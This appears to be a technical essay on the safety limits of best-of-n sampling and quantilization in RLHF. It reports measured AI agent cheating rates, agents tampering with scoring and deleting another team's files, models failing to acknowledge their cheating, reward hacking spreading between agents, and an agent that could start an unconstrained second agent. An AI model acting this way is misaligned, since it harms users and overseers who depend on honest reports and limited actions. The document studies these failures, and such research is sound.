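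The algorithm in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) is properly pessimistic. It looks for the language model that does best when an adversary chooses the reward model, because limited data leave the reward uncertain. More data would narrow the adversary's choice, whereas min(r, 5) caps scores at 5 however much data there is.

Capping the reward at 5 makes sense without pessimism if people know that no answer is worth more than 5. A score of 9 must then be wrong, and replacing it with 5 brings it closer to the answer's true value. But 5 is the most optimistic value consistent with that knowledge, so a disastrous answer that the reward model scores at 9 still ties with the best possible answer.

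Fu and colleagues give evidence that high scores deserve less trust. The reward model's predicted preference for an answer over the reference followed the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, but was less reliable above that. If this holds for other reward models, a cap acts on average like a rough uncertainty penalty, although it penalizes excellent answers as much as overrated ones.

A cap also removes the heavy tail that catastrophic Goodhart depends on. But the favourable result that Kwa and colleagues proved for light-tailed, independent errors still doesn't apply, because the cap makes the error depend on the true reward. For example, with a cap of 5, the reward model must underrate an answer truly worth 8 by at least 3, but it can overrate one truly worth 2 by up to 3.

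## What the guarantees require of the base model and of repeated use

A limit on the density ratio caps risk at a multiple of the base model's risk. To turn that multiple into a probability, a developer must know how often the base model fails and how many rounds of selection separate it from the final result. The developer needs the same information to apply Taylor's bound on a quantilizer's cost, which also requires that the part of an answer's value the reward model misses be harmful and never beneficial.

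### Showing that a risk is small

The running example assumes a base rate of one disaster in a million samples, but a developer would have to measure it. If the true rate is e, the chance that N samples contain no disaster is (1 − e)ᴺ, which falls below 5% when N reaches about 3/e. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million samples with no disasters. At a minute per sample, one person would need about 25 working years to read them.

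Selection makes the requirement stricter. For the cap to guarantee at most one disaster per million best-of-64 answers, the base rate must be below one in 64 million, and showing this takes 192 million clean samples. The developer could instead judge three million best-of-64 winners directly, which needs the same number of draws but only a sixty-fourth of the judgements. But that result holds only for the reward model used in the test, whereas clean base samples support a limit for any reward model.

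The developer also needs a judge, human or automated, that can recognize disasters. If the judge misses half of them at random, the developer needs twice as many samples, but if it always misses one kind, no number of samples is enough.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. Language-model developers can use their base model as the trusted distribution, but they don't have a good way to estimate its expected error.

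### Cheating is common enough to measure

Researchers can measure less extreme failures. The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring. In one test, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using. This is similar to the deletion of company records in the running example.

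Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra an average cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averages 4.1%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Claude Opus 5.5 also averages 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A UK government institute found higher rates in its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model.

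Suppose a developer runs best-of-16 with a grader that prefers any cheating run to any honest one. The chance of returning a cheating run is then 1 − (1 − e)¹⁶:

| Model and test | Cheating rate, single run | Ceiling for best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan | 0.8% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Gray Swan | 4.1% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gray Swan, ends of the interval | 1.2% to 7.8% | 18% to 73% |
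| Claude 4.7 Opus, UK hacking tests | 9.1% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4, UK hacking tests | 14.1% | 91% |

The uncertainty about Claude Opus 5.5 alone is wide enough that the ceiling could be either tolerable or useless. An average over scenarios also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that always cheated in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, and selection couldn't raise it. But a developer whose task resembled that one scenario would get a cheating run every time.

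Real graders may do less damage than the ceiling allows. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With ordinary prompts, 41.5% of runs passed, 26.1% honestly and 15.4% by cheating. If a model had these rates on every task, best-of-16 with a pass/fail grader and random tie-breaking would return a cheating run about 37% of the time, against a ceiling of 93%. This rate is higher than 15.4% only because selection discards the failed runs.

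Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on the audit. Kouremetis cites two earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. In his own audit, 37.1% of passing runs involved cheating. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so the true rates may well have differed, but a developer who had relied on the lowest figure would have expected best-of-16 to cheat at most about 5% of the time.

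Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace an audit, because models don't reliably report it. The AI Security Institute, which ran the UK tests, found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) treats both human inspection and model judges as potentially unreliable, and plants loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect their use. The resulting count is reliable for the planted loopholes but leaves out any other exploits.

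### A rate measured in one setting may not hold in another

The cap is a multiple of the base model's risk on the given prompt, and other agents can change that risk. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a grader had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

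In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If runs are independent, the chance that best-of-16 selects a cheating run is at most nearly 100% at the first rate and 28% at the second. A developer who measured the lower rate on isolated agents and then let them share notes would be calculating this limit from the wrong rate.

Sharing notes among the candidates is worse, because the draws are no longer independent. The limit of n times e still holds if e is each candidate's actual chance of cheating, including any effect of what the others shared, but nobody can measure that chance by testing candidates one at a time.

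### An imitation of careful people can be less careful

A base model that imitates people who would never cause the disaster doesn't inherit their safety record, for reasons Cohen and colleagues explain. A language model trained to predict human text is roughly such an imitation, so a developer can't rely on choosing one to avoid measurement.

Training penalizes the imitation much more for giving too little probability to things people do than for giving a little probability to things they never do. Suppose the trusted people never take some action and the imitation takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the people from the imitation is then only about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitation has zero KL divergence from the imitation but infinite KL divergence from the people. A small KL divergence from the imitation therefore doesn't guarantee a small one from the people.

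More data only slowly lowers the probability that a learned base model gives to an action the demonstrators never take. After a million decisions without the action, a simple Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the action's frequency still gives it a probability of about one in a million, which is the base rate in the running example.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that assigns a weight to every computable account of how people behave, with more weight on shorter accounts. One account might be that people keep behaving as they always have, and another that they do so until some unprecedented event and then pursue as much reward as possible. If the second account takes Δ extra bits to write down, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Both accounts fit the evidence equally well until the event occurs, so more demonstrations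 of ordinary behaviour can't change the ratio of their weights.

When the event happens, a policy that switches to pursuing reward has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. With Δ = 20, a KL budget of 14 nats would let reinforcement learning make the switch certain. The imitator would switch about once in a million times, and best-of-64 could raise this to about 64 in a million. Best-of-n still multiplies the imitator's risk by at most n, but the theorem sets a lower bound on that risk.

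That floor depends on Δ, which nobody knows for a real model. Δ includes the length of a program that searches for high-reward behaviour, and if that length were a few hundred bits, the risk under best-of-n would be negligible. The ideal imitator is also uncomputable. Cohen and colleagues offer it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction, and suggest that better predictors may come to share its weakness.

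### The teacher who stopped talking

Their experiment tests part of the argument on a real model. They trained an agent built on the Mixtral base model to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, also played by Mixtral. A second model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. They set a fixed limit on the agent's total KL divergence over a 256-token episode.

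With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student earned a neutral reward of 0.5, and the student kept giving empty replies when the teacher was silent. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence. The base model then predicted more silence, so staying quiet used almost none of the remaining budget. The agents with 10 nats did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat agents' in 89%.

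A policy within 10 nats of the base model can make a behaviour certain if the base model produces it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent that behaved this way stayed within 10 nats of the base model but moved more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates.

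These budgets are large by the standards of best-of-n. Ten nats corresponds to n = 60,000 and 20 nats to more than a billion, so the experiment gives more reason to worry about reinforcement learning than about best-of-16. The silence was also harmless. Only a few trained agents support the result. The researchers ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and dropped one of the four because that agent had learned too little.

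With the same total budget, longer conversations did not constrain the agent more. Silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the budget per token was smaller. A developer who sets a fixed limit per token therefore gives the agent more room as the text gets longer.

### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed remedy applies pessimism to the imitation instead of the reward. A pessimistic imitator keeps every account of the people's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose three accounts give a safe action probabilities of 100%, 90% and 70%, and a dangerous one 0%, 10% and 30%. The imitator then takes the safe action with probability 70%, never takes the dangerous one, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time.

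If the true account is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people it imitates do. It therefore gives zero probability to any action they never take, and best-of-n sampling keeps it at zero because it multiplies an action's probability by at most n. With such a base model, best-of-n would have the guarantee a developer wants, without anyone having to sample three million answers.

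Nobody can yet build this imitator for language, because the exact version requires an impossible amount of computation. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there are good grounds for thinking that its members represent every important account of the people's behaviour. Models with the same pretraining are unlikely to do so, for the same reason that they overrate the same answers. The theory does show that requests for help must become rare in the long run, because the cubes of the successive probabilities of asking add up to a finite number.

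### Selecting at every step multiplies the cap

The cap of n applies to a single round of selection. If an agent uses best-of-n at every step, the caps multiply. With best-of-4 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the base model. Drawing four complete runs and choosing the best takes the same amount of sampling but makes no run more than four times as likely.

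Whether it matters if we select at each step or among whole runs depends on the harm. If a single bad action is enough to cause the harm, and the base model takes one with probability e at each step, then ten rounds of best-of-4 cause it with probability at most about 40e. Choosing among four whole runs gives the same limit, since each run has ten chances to go wrong.

When a disaster requires an unlikely combination of choices, applying best-of-n at each step can make it far more likely than applying best-of-n to whole runs. Suppose a disaster happens only if the agent makes a certain choice at all ten steps, and the base model makes that choice a quarter of the time. The base model then causes a disaster in about one run per million. If the reward model scores that choice highest, best-of-4 at each step makes it 68% of the time, and all ten times in 2.2% of runs. Choosing among four whole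 runs would cause a disaster in at most four runs per million.

So the simplest remedy is to select among complete runs. But then good steps from different runs can't be combined, so a long task may need many more attempts. A developer can instead select at a few points during the run and multiply the caps, so three rounds of best-of-4 have a combined cap of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

### Making one choice and keeping to it

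*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a quantilizer that can act over a long period without compounding the risk. Its environment has a finite number of states, some of which are corrupt, meaning that their reported reward is false. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose reported reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays. Because it makes only one random choice, staying longer doesn't increase the chance that it picked a corrupt state.

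If at most a share s of the states are corrupt and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the right threshold limits the average loss per step to

$$1 - (1 - \sqrt{s})^2$$

The limit is 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt and 0.19 when 1% are. Everitt and colleagues prove that without some restriction on the corruption, no agent can have a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst agent.

For the guarantee to hold, the agent must be able to reach every state and stay in any of them, and good states must be plentiful. The agent must also visit every state before it chooses, so the method can't be used where a single visit could be disastrous.

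In their test, the agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile reported a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and up to four good tiles were worth 0.9. An ordinary learning agent settled on the corrupt tile and earned a true reward below 0.04. With the threshold at 0.8, the quantilizer's true reward averaged 0.05 with one good tile, 0.50 with two and 0.77 with four. The results varied greatly between runs, as one would expect from an agent that makes a single random choice and keeps to it.

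In most tasks, an agent can't earn reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose a whole plan of action. Picking at random among the high-scoring plans gives little protection if most of them get their reward from the same error, which may happen when there is one corrupt state and a thousand routes to it. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate plans to earn their reward in separate sets of states. They describe the resulting agent as "for theoretical purposes only", because it would have to evaluate every possible plan.

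If hidden harm is a sum of penalties, each attached to a particular state, a plan's expected harm depends only on how often it visits each state. The developer can then limit the increase in visits instead of the increase in the probability of whole sequences, which is more tractable. When the environment is finite and fully known, an algorithm can find the best plan within that limit in polynomial time, as in ordinary planning. But the assumption excludes harm that arises only from a combination of states, unless the description of each state includes what led up to it. For an agent that writes text, that would require a separate state for every possible history.

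### Distillation hides the number of draws

Developers also repeat selection across versions of a model, as Meta did when it trained its Llama models on best-of-n winners. Suppose the training is perfect, so that a single draw from the new model has the same distribution as best-of-10 from the old one. The share of the new model's answers at or below the original percentile F is then F¹⁰. Applying best-of-10 to the new model gives F¹⁰⁰, and after five rounds the result is

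$$F^{10^5}$$

which is the distribution of best-of-100,000 from the original model. At no point did the developer draw more than ten answers to a prompt. A disaster that the original model produced once in a million samples could now appear in up to 9.5% of answers.

The calculation assumes that the same reward model ranks the answers in every round. Replacing it between rounds may reduce the compounding, because a new reward model won't necessarily give the same errors high scores, but the worst case is still a factor of ten per round.

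In actual training, the cap on repeated distillation depends on how closely each new model imitates the winning answers. If the first round produces 100,000 winning answers, they contain at most one disaster on average, but the cap doesn't cover what a model learns from that example, which it may ignore or generalize from. A careful developer would therefore measure the failure rate of each new version instead of multiplying up from the first version's rate. Drawing every round's candidates from the original model would stop the caps from multiplying, but it would also remove most of the reason for distilling repeatedly.

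### When the reward model misses benefits as well as harms

Carey extended Taylor's bound to reward models that also miss benefits. He wrote the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden value, which may be positive or negative, and assumed that this hidden value averages at least −k under the base distribution. This means that the people who gave the demonstrations don't often do the things they forgot to penalize.

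If no answer has a hidden value above c, the developer can measure every answer's cost from that ceiling. The cost is then never negative and averages at most k + c under the base distribution. A q-quantilizer multiplies it by at most 1/q, which gives Carey's extension of the theorem:

$$\text{expected true reward} \;\ge\; \text{expected proxy reward} - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}$$

The last term shows how much possible benefits weaken the guarantee, because they can offset hidden harms in the base distribution's average.

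The next table puts numbers on the theorems. The proxy reward is the percentile, so the base model averages 0.5, and k is 0.02.

| What the proxy reward can miss | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of any size, no benefit | Quantilize, top 20% | 0.80 |
| Harm of any size, benefit up to 0.1 | Quantilize, top 49% | 0.61 |
| Harm of any size, benefit up to 0.5 | Imitate | 0.48 |
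| Harm up to 0.2, benefit of any size | Take the top-scoring answer | 0.80 |
| Harm up to 0.7, benefit of any size | Imitate | 0.48 |
| Harm and benefit of any size | Imitate | 0.48 |

If a hidden benefit can make an answer worth just 0.1 more than its score, the best quantilizer has to keep about half of the base model's answers instead of a fifth. By the same argument for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q, the best n falls from 6 to 2 and the guarantee falls from 0.74 to 0.53.

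When only harm has a limit, a quantilizer's guarantee lies between the guarantee for imitating and the guarantee for always taking the top answer, so it never beats both. When neither harm nor benefit has a limit, an adversary can assign a huge harm to an answer that has become more likely and an equally huge benefit to one that has become less likely. The two then cancel under the base distribution but not under the new one.

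Which row applies depends on a judgement about the task. The first row suits an assistant with access to a company's records. A general-purpose agent running a research programme might do a great deal of hidden harm or hidden good, in which case the theory implies that no selection should be used. That is too cautious for most purposes, because it is based on the assumption that an adversary might really choose the hidden values.

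### Carey's experiments did not follow the theorems closely

Carey's quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, where the theorems gave no guarantee. They did slightly worse than imitation in pinball, even though they had a guarantee there. The hidden values in these tasks were not the worst an adversary could have chosen.

The pinball quantilizers may also have been poor approximations. With the car and the robot, imitating a smaller top fraction raised the proxy reward, as it should. In pinball there was no clear trend, so the networks apparently failed to reproduce what made the top games score highly. There were only 380 pinball games, compared with 901 demonstrations for the car and 3,835 for the robot, so the top 1% was about four games, which is very little to learn from.

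In all three tasks, Carey ranked complete episodes rather than single moves, so selection happened once per game. Picking the best-scoring moves one at a time would have made the combined cap far larger.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a few bits?

Some critics object that a q-quantilizer is equivalent, up to a constant, to a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. If strategies are random programs, any b-bit strategy has probability at least about 2^(−b), so a quantilizer that keeps the top 2^(−b) does about as well as the best b-bit strategy. Conversely, an optimizer can choose from a fixed pseudorandom list of strategies. One of roughly the first 2ᵇ will be in the top 2^(−b), and giving its position takes about b bits. Since restricting an AI system's output to a few bits doesn't convincingly make a very capable system safe, the critics conclude that quantilizing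 doesn't either.

The second half of the argument describes best-of-n exactly. When n is 64, the reward model's only contribution to the answer is to choose one of the 64 candidates the base model generates, which takes six bits. If none of those candidates is disastrous, the chosen answer can't be either.

The probability of drawing a harmful strategy depends on the base distribution. Among random programs, a harmful strategy with a 20-bit description appears at least about once in a million draws. A model of how people behave might give the same strategy a far lower probability, however short its description. The equivalence concerns how much proxy reward the two systems can get, whereas a trusted base distribution is supposed to reduce harm.

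The theorem by Cohen and colleagues partly restores the objection, because an ideal imitator does give simple strategies appreciable probability in new situations. Repetition strengthens the objection further. Ten steps of best-of-4 supply 20 bits, and a thousand best-of-64 choices in a row supply 6,000 bits, enough to specify a substantial program.

### Raising the setting until something breaks

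Demski and Garrabrant see the appeal of quantilizing, which is like picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The apple is very likely fine, even though nobody has inspected it. But they worry about the person who chooses how hard to select, because selecting harder seems to improve performance while the risk rises, until "(possibly sudden) failure".

Suppose the harmful answers are exactly the top 0.1% by proxy reward:

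| Top fraction kept | Average percentile | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.950 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.995 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 100% |

Each step down the table raises the proxy reward slightly and multiplies the harm by ten, so a developer who judged the setting by proxy reward alone would see each step as an improvement.

For a single round of selection, doubling 1/q or n at most doubles the worst-case limit, so a small change can't take that limit from negligible to near certain. When selection is repeated at every step, the increase compounds, and going from best-of-4 to best-of-8 over ten steps multiplies the combined limit by 1,024.

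Mild selection may also give up little reward. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets and losing every race. It scored only about 20% higher than a winning boat. They suggest that a quantilizer could give up that 20% and choose at random among many winning routes. If every high-scoring answer is harmful, however, no setting helps, and the developer needs a better reward model.

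Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because the selection code sits outside the model, where an answer can't rewrite it directly. But an agent with access to computing power could start a second agent that has no selection limit. The cap limits how often best-of-n chooses a run that does this, but not what the second agent does afterwards.
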